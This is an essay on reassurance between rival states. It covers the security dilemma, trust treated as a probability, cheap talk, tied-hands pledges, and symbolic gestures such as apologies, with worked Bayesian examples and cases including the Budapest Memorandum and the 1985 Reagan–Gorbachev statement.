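# Symbolic Reassurance and Verifiable Conduct in Building Trust Between States

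## What a state doubts about its rival and how evidence can change its mind

In the study of international relations, reassurance is an attempt by one government to convince a rival that their aims are compatible, so that the rival has less reason to arm, form hostile alliances or strike first. Governments have tried it with speeches, visits, apologies, troop withdrawals and treaties that let foreign inspectors onto their bases. Scholars have used game theory, laboratory experiments and diplomatic history to study which of these should persuade a rival. A similar question now arises about companies that develop artificial intelligence and promise to do so safely.

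### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each has to look after its own safety. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described the resulting problem: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. States can rarely protect themselves without alarming others, as a householder can by barring the windows.

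Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring British forces nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British view half correct. Germany's navy was directed against Britain, but the British tended to forget that they could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

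In the pure form of the security dilemma, both states would be content to leave each other alone, but they compete because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Real cases seldom fit this form, and this one did not. A government inside such a rivalry cannot easily tell whether the other state is an aggressor or would also be content to leave it alone.

### Trust as a probability

Formal work on the problem sorts states into two types. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a rival that cooperates; a hostile state prefers the exploitation. Both types dislike being the one exploited. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the two types these payoffs, where "defect" covers arming, cheating or whatever else would take advantage of a cooperative rival:

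| Outcome | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the rival defects | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state does better by defecting whatever its rival does, while a benign state wants to match its rival, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Officials sometimes reason in these terms. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared the results if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither built. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

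Trust is the probability that one side assigns to the other being trustworthy, which here means benign. The definition goes back to the political scientist Andrew Kydd. According to Wheeler (2008), Kydd's 2005 book treats trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

The payoffs determine how much trust a benign state needs before it will cooperate. Let *t* be the probability it assigns to its rival being benign, and suppose that a benign rival would cooperate and a hostile one would not. Cooperating yields 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average and defecting yields *t*, so cooperating is better only if *t* is above 1/2. Two benign states that each see a 40% chance that the other is benign will both defect and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

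The threshold rises with vulnerability. If being exploited costs *L* instead of 1, a benign state needs *t* to exceed *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 4/5 when *L* is 4. Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars fits this pattern. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself. Austria bordered strong states and would already have been in grave danger by then, so it needed far more confidence before it could relax.

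Reassurance is an attempt to raise *t*. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that it makes sense only if the receiver is unsure of the sender's aims and those aims don't clash so badly with its own that the sender would rather grab what it wants at once. The receiver must also be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, since otherwise the sender gains nothing by calming it. A reassuring state tries to show that its aims are compatible with its rival's, to avoid damaging opposition. In coercive bargaining, where both sides already know that they want the same asset, a state tries to appear less compatible than it is so that the rival will concede more.

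Wheeler, following the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects to treating trust as a probability. He argues that predicting another party's self-interest differs from trusting that party, because trust includes the expectation that the other will do right even when it could gain by cheating. In *Trusting Enemies*, he looks for trust in the personal relationships between leaders. Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, distinguish trust from confidence and look for it in states that have stopped hedging, which means taking precautions in case a partner lets them down. Trust in that sense seems scarce. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, found that most European microstates accept only arrangements that give them a large say in joint decisions and include opt-out clauses and expiry dates.

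How people define trust affects what they ask about it. Someone who sees trust as a personal bond will ask which leaders have dealt with each other and whether any trust survives when one of them leaves office. Someone who defines it as the absence of hedging will see a treaty full of inspections as a sign that trust is missing, however well the treaty works. Someone who treats trust as a probability will ask how far a given act should change the estimate, and will decide separately whether to hedge, since that also depends on the stakes. A government that is 95% confident in its rival may still sensibly insure itself if betrayal would destroy it. The probability definition is more useful to an official who must answer a rival's offer before any bond exists, though it leaves out the moral expectation that Hollis cared about.

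### Four doubts

A government may doubt several things about its rival, and the evidence for each is different. A single figure for trust can hide these differences.

A state's most basic doubt about its rival concerns the rival's aims. Yoder distinguishes the content of those aims, or how much the rival wants, from their intensity, or how badly it wants it. A rival may be tolerable if it makes large claims but would not fight for them, or if it cares intensely about something small. Aims also differ from issue to issue. In Yoder's example, the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the existing rules of the international economy.

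Capability is a separate matter. Grey's argument to the king rested on what Germany could do with a superior fleet, whatever it intended at the time. Evidence of capability consists largely of counts of ships, troops and missiles. It bears more directly on *L*, the damage that a mistaken judgment would do, than on *t*.

A government may also doubt whether its rival is keeping a particular promise. Andornino and Caffarena (2024), in *From Trust Deficits to Pervasive Mistrust*, call keeping one's word the high road to being seen as trustworthy, but they add two limits. A state can show that it keeps its word only once an agreement exists, and doing so gives the other side confidence that it will reciprocate, but not that it has made the other side's interests part of its own. Breaking a promise seems to have wider effects than keeping one. In their account, China's failure to honour its World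 Trade Organization commitments alienated successive American governments and the European Union, and the damage spread beyond trade.

The last doubt is whether a state's aims will last. Jervis points out that leaders who sincerely support the existing order cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, because values change and new opportunities arise. A change in a state's aims is called a type shift. A power shift can have the same effect on a rival without any change in aims, when a state that cooperated because stronger states constrained it grows strong enough to stop.

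Settling one of these doubts may not settle the others. A state can comply with every clause of a treaty and still want its neighbour's territory, while a government with benign intentions can break a promise because it has lost control of its army.

### Cost and checkability

"Symbolic" and "verifiable" describe different properties of a state's conduct, so they are not opposites. A symbolic gesture, such as an apology or a handshake, carries great meaning but has little material effect, so the term mainly describes how much a state gives up by making it. Conduct is verifiable when another party has procedures, such as inspections, for establishing whether the state is keeping a commitment.

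The cost that matters most is the cost to a hostile state. Yoder stresses that a signal can be credible without hurting an honest sender, so long as a dishonest one would find it expensive. A costly signal of benign aims is therefore an act that a hostile state would find more expensive than a benign one would. Four familiar acts fall roughly as follows:

| Act | Cost to a hostile state | What the rival can check |
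|---|---|---|
| Peace speech | Close to nothing, unless some audience will punish a breach | That the leader gave it, but not whether the leader meant it |
| Leader's visit | Small in material terms, sometimes larger in domestic politics | The visit itself, completely; the intentions behind it, hardly at all |
| Announced troop cut | Large if the state carries it out, small if it only announces it | Some of it, depending on the rival's own intelligence and access |
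| Inspected missile elimination | Large if the missiles were useful | The destruction of the declared missiles, closely; hidden ones, much less well |

How easily a rival can verify an action is separate from how difficult that action would be for a hostile government. A leader's visit is easy to verify because the whole world watches it, yet a hostile government could arrange one almost as easily as a benign government could. Similarly, a state might invite inspectors to watch it scrap obsolete missiles that it wanted to get rid of anyway. The rival would be certain that the missiles were gone, but the state would have given up little. Conversely, a state might abandon a secret weapons programme at great expense and have no way to prove it.

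A rival can check whether a state carried out an act, but what the act implies about the state's aims depends on whether a state with different aims would have done the same.

### Weighing the evidence

The likelihood ratio puts a number on that. It is the probability of an observation if the sender is trustworthy, divided by its probability if the sender is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

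**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.**

Suppose a government thinks its rival is trustworthy with probability 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. If the rival's leader makes a statement that a benign leader and a hostile one would both have made, the likelihood ratio is 1 and trust stays at 1/3, however moving the statement was. If the rival instead does something that a benign state is four times as likely to do as a hostile one, the odds become 4 to 2 and trust rises to 2/3. Under the payoffs in the first table, that is enough to change the government's decision if it is benign itself, because a benign state cooperates only when its trust is above 1/2.

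If there were 300 such rivals, 100 benign and 200 hostile, and 80% of the benign states and 20% of the hostile ones would carry out an act, then 80 benign states and 40 hostile ones would act. Two thirds of those that act would be benign. Inaction is also evidence. Only 20 of the 180 states that do nothing would be benign, so trust in a state that fails to act should drop to 1/9.

That last figure assumes that most benign states would find the act easy enough to do. If only 8% of benign states and 2% of hostile ones would do it, the ratio for acting is still 4, but trust in a state that does nothing falls only to about 32%, hardly below where it began. Yoder argues that the best-known reassuring acts have serious drawbacks for benign states too, because a state that cuts its forces is weaker against third parties as well as against the rival it wants to calm. Holding back from such an act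 is therefore weak evidence of hostility.

The same ratio shows why it matters whether a rival can check an act. Suppose the act is a troop cut that the rival cannot observe, and that a further 60% of hostile states would announce the cut without making it. Then 80% of each type make the announcement, so its ratio is 1, whereas a cut the rival could observe would have a ratio of 4. Inspectors who could expose the false announcements would restore the ratio to 4.

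In practice, disputes are usually about the ratio's denominator, which is how often a hostile state would have done the same. Yoder describes American observers facing this problem with China in the early 2000s. China had not yet shown any significant wish to overturn the existing order, but a China that did wish to would also have behaved well, to avoid containment while its economy grew. Years of cooperative conduct could therefore have a ratio not far above 1. For the ratio to be high, benign states must have some reason to accept a risk that hostile ones refuse. Kydd (2000) bases his theory of reassurance on this condition in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, arguing that reassurance works between trustworthy states if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

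Offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions, conclude that governments must act as if the worst were true. If that means starting from a trust of zero, no evidence can help, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Yoder and Haynes answer that a rational state should not ignore an act that benign states are more likely to perform. That seems right, but the pessimists have a better argument when *L*, the loss from being exploited, is large. If *L* is 99 on the scale used above, a benign state needs 99% trust before it cooperates, and to get there from 1/3 it would need evidence with a ratio of 198. Evidence with a ratio of 4 would be informative but far from sufficient.

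The formula also describes how evidence should change beliefs, but people may not revise them that way. Yoder and Haynes call a signal objectively credible if benign states are more likely than others to send it, and subjectively credible to the degree that policymakers revise their beliefs in response. The two can differ widely. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because their leaders misjudge each other's motives. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on the American public, respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

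## Deciding whether a statement is evidence

Most attempts at reassurance begin with words. A foreign ministry can declare peaceful intentions without giving anything up, binding itself to anything, or saying anything that others can check. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk. It may be sincere, but a rival cannot tell from the statement alone.

### When talk informs

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much one party can learn from another's cheap talk depends on how far their interests overlap.

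Suppose an ally asks for military aid. Its true need lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the ally knows it. The donor wants to send exactly what the ally needs, while the ally wants 1/20 more than that. If the donor believed every figure, the ally would add 1/20 to the true one, so the donor cannot rely on exact figures. The ally can still credibly describe its need using at most three rough categories, which are small (below 2/15), moderate (2/15 to 7/15) and large (above 7/15). The donor responds with the middle of each range, which is 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. An ally on the border between small and moderate needs 2/15 and wants about 0.18, which is halfway between the two corresponding shipments, so it gains nothing by misdescribing its need.

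If the ally wanted 1/4 or more above its need, even rough descriptions of that need would be uninformative, and the donor would do best to ignore them. By contrast, two navies that both want to avoid a collision can believe each other's announcements about which side they will pass on, because neither gains by lying.

### Why "we are peaceful" fails

Rivals in a security dilemma are in a worse position than the ally and its donor. Under the payoffs in the previous section, a hostile or benign state gets 0 if both sides defect. If it persuades its rival to cooperate, it gets 2, either by exploiting the rival if it is hostile or by cooperating in return if it is benign. Both types gain equally from being believed, so both will say that they are peaceful, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

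A benign state that has decided out of fear to arm in self-defence will also say that it is peaceful, because it still prefers a rival that cooperates (payoff 1) to one that defects (payoff 0). Its claim would be a poor guide to what it is about to do, even though it would be true of its aims.

Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay modeled this problem formally in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013). In such models, a state may defect merely because it suspects that its rival suspects it, so small doubts can grow. Acharya and Ramsay found that even minimal misperceptions could prevent cooperation, and that in many situations letting the states talk beforehand did not help. Using different assumptions, Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that cheap talk could bring the probability of an arms race close to zero if states determined to arm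 were rare enough. This finding offers little reassurance to a government that thinks its rival is probably hostile.

The usual reply to offensive realists, who claim that reassurance is hopeless, is that states can do more than talk. Yoder and Haynes describe the view that a rational benign state should always be able to find a cooperative signal costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. Acharya and Ramsay's result does not contradict this view, because it concerns only costless messages. It shows that talk can fail even between states that would both rather cooperate, which is a narrower conclusion than the offensive realists' claim.

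People don't always discount costless words as heavily as they should under the theory. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) found that 54% of respondents in one condition thought a threat was credible even though it cost the sender nothing. In Quek's earlier experiments, where participants played for money, 51% of an online sample and 56% of a laboratory sample gave way to costless threats. But these experiments tested threats, not reassurances. They also compared costless threats with costly ones rather than with silence, so the figures don't show how much effect the words had.

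Reassuring arguments seem to have less effect. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider reasons to be less afraid, including economic interdependence, nuclear weapons and the possibility that the other side felt threatened too. These prompts did little to make respondents feel less threatened.

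### A reputation worth protecting

A statement can be evidence if lying would harm the speaker later. Anne Sartori, in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), argues that states often speak honestly because they want others to believe them in future disputes. If others catch a state bluffing, they may ignore its later threats even when it means them.

How far reputation restrains a liar depends on the stakes. Suppose a state's lie is sure to be exposed, and the state will then lose influence worth 1 in every later year. If it values each year at 90% of the year before, its total loss is 9, so it benefits from lying only if the lie gains it more than that. Reputation therefore protects a listener best in routine diplomacy and worst against a surprise attack that could settle the whole rivalry.

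A reputation for honesty differs from a reputation for restraint. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that a state may bluff in disputes yet keep every agreement it makes. They focus on the promise, made alongside a demand, to ask for nothing more if the other state complies. They expected a record of restraint to make such promises more credible, and military power to make them less so, because a strong state can easily make another demand.

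They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who played policy advisers in an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader said that he looked forward to peaceful relations, but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

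| Outcome | Effect of a record of restraint | Effect of Chinese military superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's assurance (5-point scale) | +0.34 | −0.18 |
| Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | No significant effect | +0.40 |
| Resolve to reject the demand (4-point scale) | −0.29 | −0.18 |

A good record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, and it did not make China's threat any less credible. The effect was modest. On a scale from 0 to 4, average belief in China's assurance was 1.72 when it had pressed Vietnam and 2.06, roughly the midpoint, when it had kept its word. China's record explained about 2% of the variation in respondents' answers. The study also can't show whether they were reacting to the broken deal or to the aggression, because the China that pressed Vietnam had done both.

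The finding about power implies that a state's strength can make its promises of restraint harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's account of Mao's decision to enter the Korean War. The American advance across the 38th parallel in October 1950 convinced Mao that war with the United States was inevitable, and he dismissed the promises of restraint that followed.

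### Statements that carry a price

Some statements harm a state's interests as soon as it makes them. Robert Trager argues in "Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy" (2010) that even private diplomacy can convey information because governments react to what they hear. A state that receives a threat may arm, look for allies or treat the speaker as an enemy for years. Governments therefore have reason not to threaten lightly, and a threat suggests that the issue matters to the government making it.

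General professions of peace seldom provoke anyone, so a government usually loses nothing by making them. Other reassurances require the speaker to give something up. For example, a government that publicly accepts its neighbour's ownership of a disputed province weakens its own later claim and angers citizens who want the province back. A government planning to seize the province would lose more by making that statement than one with no such plan, so the statement is some evidence that the government does not plan to seize it.

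### Public pledges that tie hands

Leaders can also tie their own hands by making a promise that will harm them if they break it. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished this from sinking costs, which means taking a loss immediately, whatever happens later. Leaders who tie their hands take a loss only if they break the promise. If voters or other supporters punish them for breaking it, scholars call the punishment an audience cost.

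Under the earlier payoffs, a hostile state gets 2 by exploiting a cooperative rival and 1 by cooperating with it. If the penalty for breaking such a pledge is 0.5, the hostile state will make the pledge, break it and get 1.5. If the penalty is 1.5, exploitation yields only 0.5, so the state does better to keep its word. It will still make the pledge, since it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In either case, a benign rival learns nothing about the other state's aims from the pledge, but with the larger penalty it can cooperate safely.

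Researchers disagree about whether publics punish leaders who break peaceful promises. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out Or Backing In?*, asked Americans about a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then used force. Respondents punished this inconsistency, as they did when a president threatened force and then backed down. A president who cited new information recovered more of the lost approval after abandoning a threat than after breaking a promise to stay out, which suggests that broken peaceful promises may be harder to explain away. Kai Quek found a similar penalty in a 2017 survey experiment. However, when Takei and Paolino repeated the test by Levy and colleagues in 2023, they did not find the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out.

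A penalty reassures a rival only if the rival believes it is real. Quek studied this problem in 2017 with 1,707 American adults online. Each read about a country that threatened war unless another withdrew from disputed territory. In the tied-hands version, respondents learned that the country would face a penalty if it failed to carry out its threat. The penalty was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from none to extremely high. Respondents then rated the threat's credibility from 0 to 6, and the averages were 4.45 for no penalty, 4.18 for the low one and 4.91 for the high one. Only the high penalty made the threat more credible. Similarly, in the worked example above, a small penalty left a hostile state's conduct unchanged.

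The results call for caution because the experiment concerned threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. The wording also mattered a great deal. Another group read about a threat described as having a sunk cost of 0 and gave it an average rating of only 3.42, about one point below the other costless threat. That gap is twice the effect of the highest penalty.

Outside experiments, there is little evidence that audience costs settle crises. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs played much of a role in any of them. According to *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021), an opponent can also lower the public penalty for backing down from a threat by making a counterthreat, offering reassurance or framing the retreat as the right thing to do. A leader who wants to break a peaceful pledge might similarly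 point to a provocation by the other side. A listener should ask how large the penalty would be after the leader had given the public an excuse.

### The Budapest Memorandum

On 5 December 1994 the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on security assurances in Budapest. Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

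In return, the other three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and to refrain from using force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked in alliance with a nuclear power. If Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, they would seek help for it from the United Nations Security Council. All four governments agreed to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments.

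In the Budapest Memorandum, no state promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because they reserved "guarantees" for military commitments such as those to NATO allies. The memorandum provided for no court or sanctions, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

A hostile Russia would have signed the Budapest Memorandum as readily as a benign one, because it got nuclear weapons removed from a neighbour's territory in exchange for a promise it could break later. Russia's signature therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it was little evidence of Russia's intentions. Ukraine's removal of the warheads, completed in 1996, was much harder to reverse.

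Russian troops seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine invoked the promise to consult, and its acting foreign minister met his American and British counterparts in Paris on 5 March. The Russian foreign minister was in the city but did not join them. Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the referendum it was backing in Crimea, and then annexed the peninsula. Western governments imposed sanctions. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022 and vetoed another resolution the next day.

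Other governments could see the breach within days, so the weakness was in the punishment. Western governments decided on sanctions afterwards, and Russian leaders in 1994 or 2014 could only guess how severe they would be. The breach does not prove that Russia's government was lying in 1994, because it came twenty years later under a different president. Besides the assurances, Ukraine received fuel for its reactors and American money for dismantling missiles, which were worth having whatever Russia intended.

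Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, according to Cebul and colleagues. American forces intervened against his government in 2011, arguably breaking that promise. A state that disarms in exchange for assurances should ask what will keep the other side from breaking them once the weapons are gone.

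### The same sentence in 1985 and 2022

At the end of their Geneva summit in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 3 January 2022 the governments of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States affirmed the same sentence.

After the 1985 statement, the two superpowers negotiated large reductions in their nuclear forces, beginning with a 1987 treaty that eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after the January 2022 statement. Vladimir Putin warned countries that might interfere of consequences they had never seen, and three days into the war he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert.

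The wording cannot explain the difference. Reagan had been using the sentence since 1982, when the United States was expanding its nuclear forces and Soviet leaders had little reason to find his words reassuring. The sentence may have meant somewhat more in 1985, because both leaders had officials who planned how to win a nuclear war and might have objected to a joint statement that nobody could win one. Even so, later observers remember it as a turning point largely because of what the two governments did next.

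The 2022 statement was probably sincere, since none of the five governments wanted a nuclear war. But it was poor evidence of their aims, because a government that hoped to conquer a neighbour under the protection of its nuclear weapons could affirm it without lying. Putin's warnings did not strictly contradict the statement, since only the actual use of nuclear weapons would have clearly breached it. The statement therefore did not support the conclusion that Russia would avoid major war.

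### Questioning a new statement

An official who receives a reassuring statement can ask whether a deceiver would make it, who would punish a breach, and whether anyone could see the breach. The answers affect one another. Suppose a rival pledges to keep missiles out of a border province, and the official initially puts the probability that the rival is benign at 1/3. If the official thinks 80% of benign states and 60% of hostile ones would make this pledge, it is 4/3 times as likely to come from a benign state as from a hostile one, and the official's estimate rises to 40%.

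Suppose next that half of the hostile states that made the pledge would move missiles in within a year, and that the listener's satellites would detect nine in ten such moves. A benign state would then certainly go a year without a sighting, while a hostile one would have a 55% chance of doing so. A year without a sighting would raise the listener's trust from 40% to about 55%, enough for a benign listener to cooperate under the original payoffs. If the satellites detected only one move in ten, it would raise trust only to about 41%.

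A heavier penalty would deter more violations, but it would also make good behaviour weaker evidence of a rival's aims. If it cut the share of hostile states that broke the pledge from a half to a tenth, the chance that missiles would enter the province would fall from 30% to 6%. But a year in which the good satellites detected no missiles would raise trust only to about 42%, because most hostile states would be behaving well too. A government that mainly needs the province kept clear should want the heavier penalty, while one deciding whether to lower its guard elsewhere would learn more from good behaviour under the lighter one.

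## Using apologies, visits and recognition

Some gestures between governments transfer almost nothing of material value, such as a chancellor's apology for a massacre, a president's visit to an enemy's capital, or a state's recognition of another people's historic claim to land. These look like poor evidence by the tests in the last section, since many hostile governments could easily make them too. Defenders of such gestures reply that some disputes last because one side finds every available compromise insulting, and that money and inspectors cannot remove the insult.

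In 1951 Israel was three years old and desperately needed money, but it and the World Jewish Congress refused to seek compensation for the property of murdered European Jews until West Germany publicly declared its contrition. On 27 September Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the immeasurable suffering of the Jews in a speech to parliament, but claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) call the statement half-hearted but credit it with starting the reconciliation. The two governments signed a reparations agreement a year after the speech. Many Israelis remained unpersuaded. In January 1952 the opposition leader Menachem Begin addressed a protest against taking German money, which ended in a riot outside the Israeli parliament.

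### Sacred values and the price of a compromise

Researchers call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for material benefits, however large. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested what makes people more or less hostile to compromises over such values. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the respondents opposed the compromises. "Moral absolutists", who rejected any trade no matter how much their people would gain, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

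The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The "taboo" version asked the respondent's side to give up something it held dear. Another version added an incentive, such as money or a life free of violence. The "symbolic" version instead added a concession by the adversary over one of its own sacred values, which the researchers designed to leave the material terms unchanged. One of the deals for students ran as follows:

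| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Taboo | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel, and get a state in 99% of the West Bank and Gaza |
| Taboo with incentive | The same, and Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years |
| Symbolic | The same without the money, but Israel accepts that the Palestinians have a historic and legitimate claim to statehood, and apologises for every wrong done to them |

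Incentives made the non-absolutists less opposed, as ordinary bargaining theory predicts, but made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust by 48%, so if 30% of students would have done so without the concession, about 18% would have with it. They cut the odds that a refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack by about half, and cut settlers' intense support for a violent response by 75%.

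Symbolic concessions made respondents less outraged but did not seem to make them more confident that the deals would be carried out peacefully and successfully.

An apology could change a state's decision without changing its trust, as the earlier payoff table shows. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and needs trust above 50% before it will cooperate. If humiliation reduces that payoff to 1.25, the state needs trust above 80%, so it will refuse a deal if it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is benign. If an apology removes the humiliation, the state will accept with its trust still at 60%. The agreement will need other protection against cheating, because the apology has not made cheating any less likely.

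The deals were hypothetical, and people would hear about a real one from politicians and newspapers that disagreed about what it meant. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so give p-values half as large as the usual two-tailed tests would. This matters most for the settlers' average support for violence, where the p-value was about 0.06 one-tailed, or roughly 0.12 two-tailed, which is weak evidence. For students, the researchers reported that symbolic concessions reduced anger, but not that they reduced support for violence.

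A sceptic could also argue that the symbolic concessions had practical value. In one deal for settlers, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which would make the claim harder to raise again. But settlers who valued the concession for that reason should have become more confident that the peace would hold.

Assouline and Trager (2021), in *Concessions for Concession's Sake*, suggest a less generous reason why people might welcome an adversary's concession. They surveyed a representative sample of Jewish Israelis and, in a smaller study, Palestinians. They kept the terms of a settlement the same but varied which side they described as having lost the negotiation. This strongly affected approval among the Israelis, but only after the survey reminded them of Palestinian leaders celebrating attacks on Israeli civilians. On this account, indignant people want their rival to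 lose something even if they gain nothing themselves. Ginges and colleagues had instead expected people to want both sides to bear similar losses. If a public likes an apology because it humbles the other side, the other side's public will probably resent it for the same reason.

### What leaders want besides the gesture

Leaders may judge a concession differently from their publics, because they must also deal with the rest of the agreement. In February 2007, Atran, Axelrod and Davis put similar trades to leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories (*Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, 2007). Fourteen of them verified their statements for publication. The leaders rejected material incentives much as the survey respondents had, but treated a symbolic concession as a condition for serious negotiations. Those negotiations would then have to settle material issues too.

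Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return, and rejected it more emphatically when the researchers added American aid to the offer. He said that an apology was important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land. The researchers asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, whether he would seriously consider a two-state solution on the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, but wanted the Palestinians to change their textbooks and accept a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. The border condition would protect aircraft even if the recognition were insincere. Leaders may sound more flexible to visiting academics than in a negotiation.

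A grudging gesture can make matters worse. In 2000 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences, but her government also complained that unelected people still controlled Iran's army, courts and police. Mustafa Zahrani, a former senior Iranian diplomat, told Atran and Axelrod that Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup. Atran and Axelrod also say that large parts of the Muslim world dismissed Donald Rumsfeld's 2004 apology for abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had blamed a few wayward soldiers rather than American policy.

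### Apologies and the reaction at home

Governments watch how a former enemy remembers its past violence because they expect its choice of heroes and villains to influence its later conduct. *Memory, Apologies, and International Reconciliation* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2008) summarises the political scientist Jennifer Lind's comparison of Japan and West Germany. Lind found strong evidence that denying or glorifying past atrocities makes victims more fearful and distrustful, but weaker evidence that apologising reassures them.

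When Japanese prime ministers apologised for Japan's conduct in Korea, South Koreans responded with cautious optimism. Prominent Japanese conservatives then justified or denied the atrocities, and South Koreans concluded that the apologies were insincere. West German conservatives did not respond to their government's much fuller apologies by denying Nazi crimes. Lind attributes their restraint largely to the Cold War, when they wanted reunification and protection from the Soviet Union and had to reassure their NATO allies to get either. Few other countries have been under such pressure, so she expects backlash against apologies to be common.

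A nationalist backlash against an apology can reassure a rival about the current prime minister while adding to its doubts about the next one. A prime minister who apologises despite the anger accepts a loss of political support that an insincere one might avoid, which is some evidence about his own aims. But the anger is also a sign that his successor may think differently.

Lind also found that many enemies had reconciled with little or no contrition. By the early 1960s the French saw West Germany as their closest friend and security partner, although its candid textbooks and memorials to its victims came later. The United States and Japan became close allies without either apologising for its wartime atrocities. A common adversary, the Soviet Union, gave these countries a strong reason to put the past aside. States can therefore reconcile without apologies, but we cannot judge from these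 cases how much an apology would help two rivals with no common enemy.

Survey experiments have found more favourable effects. In *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion*, Kitagawa and Chu (2021) tested apologies for wartime grievances in Japan and the United States. Apologies raised approval of the apologising government among people in the country that received them. In the apologising country, people with strongly hierarchical attitudes towards groups were likely to react against the apology.

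*Apology Diplomacy* tested how an apology affects third parties in two experiments with nearly 8,000 people in the United States. Respondents read about a future Russian president who did or did not apologise for the invasion of Ukraine. The apology made them more favourable to Russia and more willing to cooperate with it, and they did not see Russia as weaker. A strong backlash in Russia, or rejection by Ukraine, reduced these benefits only mildly. That result is less discouraging than Lind's cases, but American onlookers have less to fear from a false apology than South Koreans or Ukrainians do.

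Japan and South Korea have also cooperated on the environment. Uji, Lim and Song argue that learning about this cooperation makes citizens more trusting of the rival country and more willing to cooperate with it on other matters. People can judge an existing joint project by what the other country does, while judging an apology mostly means deciding whether the other country is sincere.

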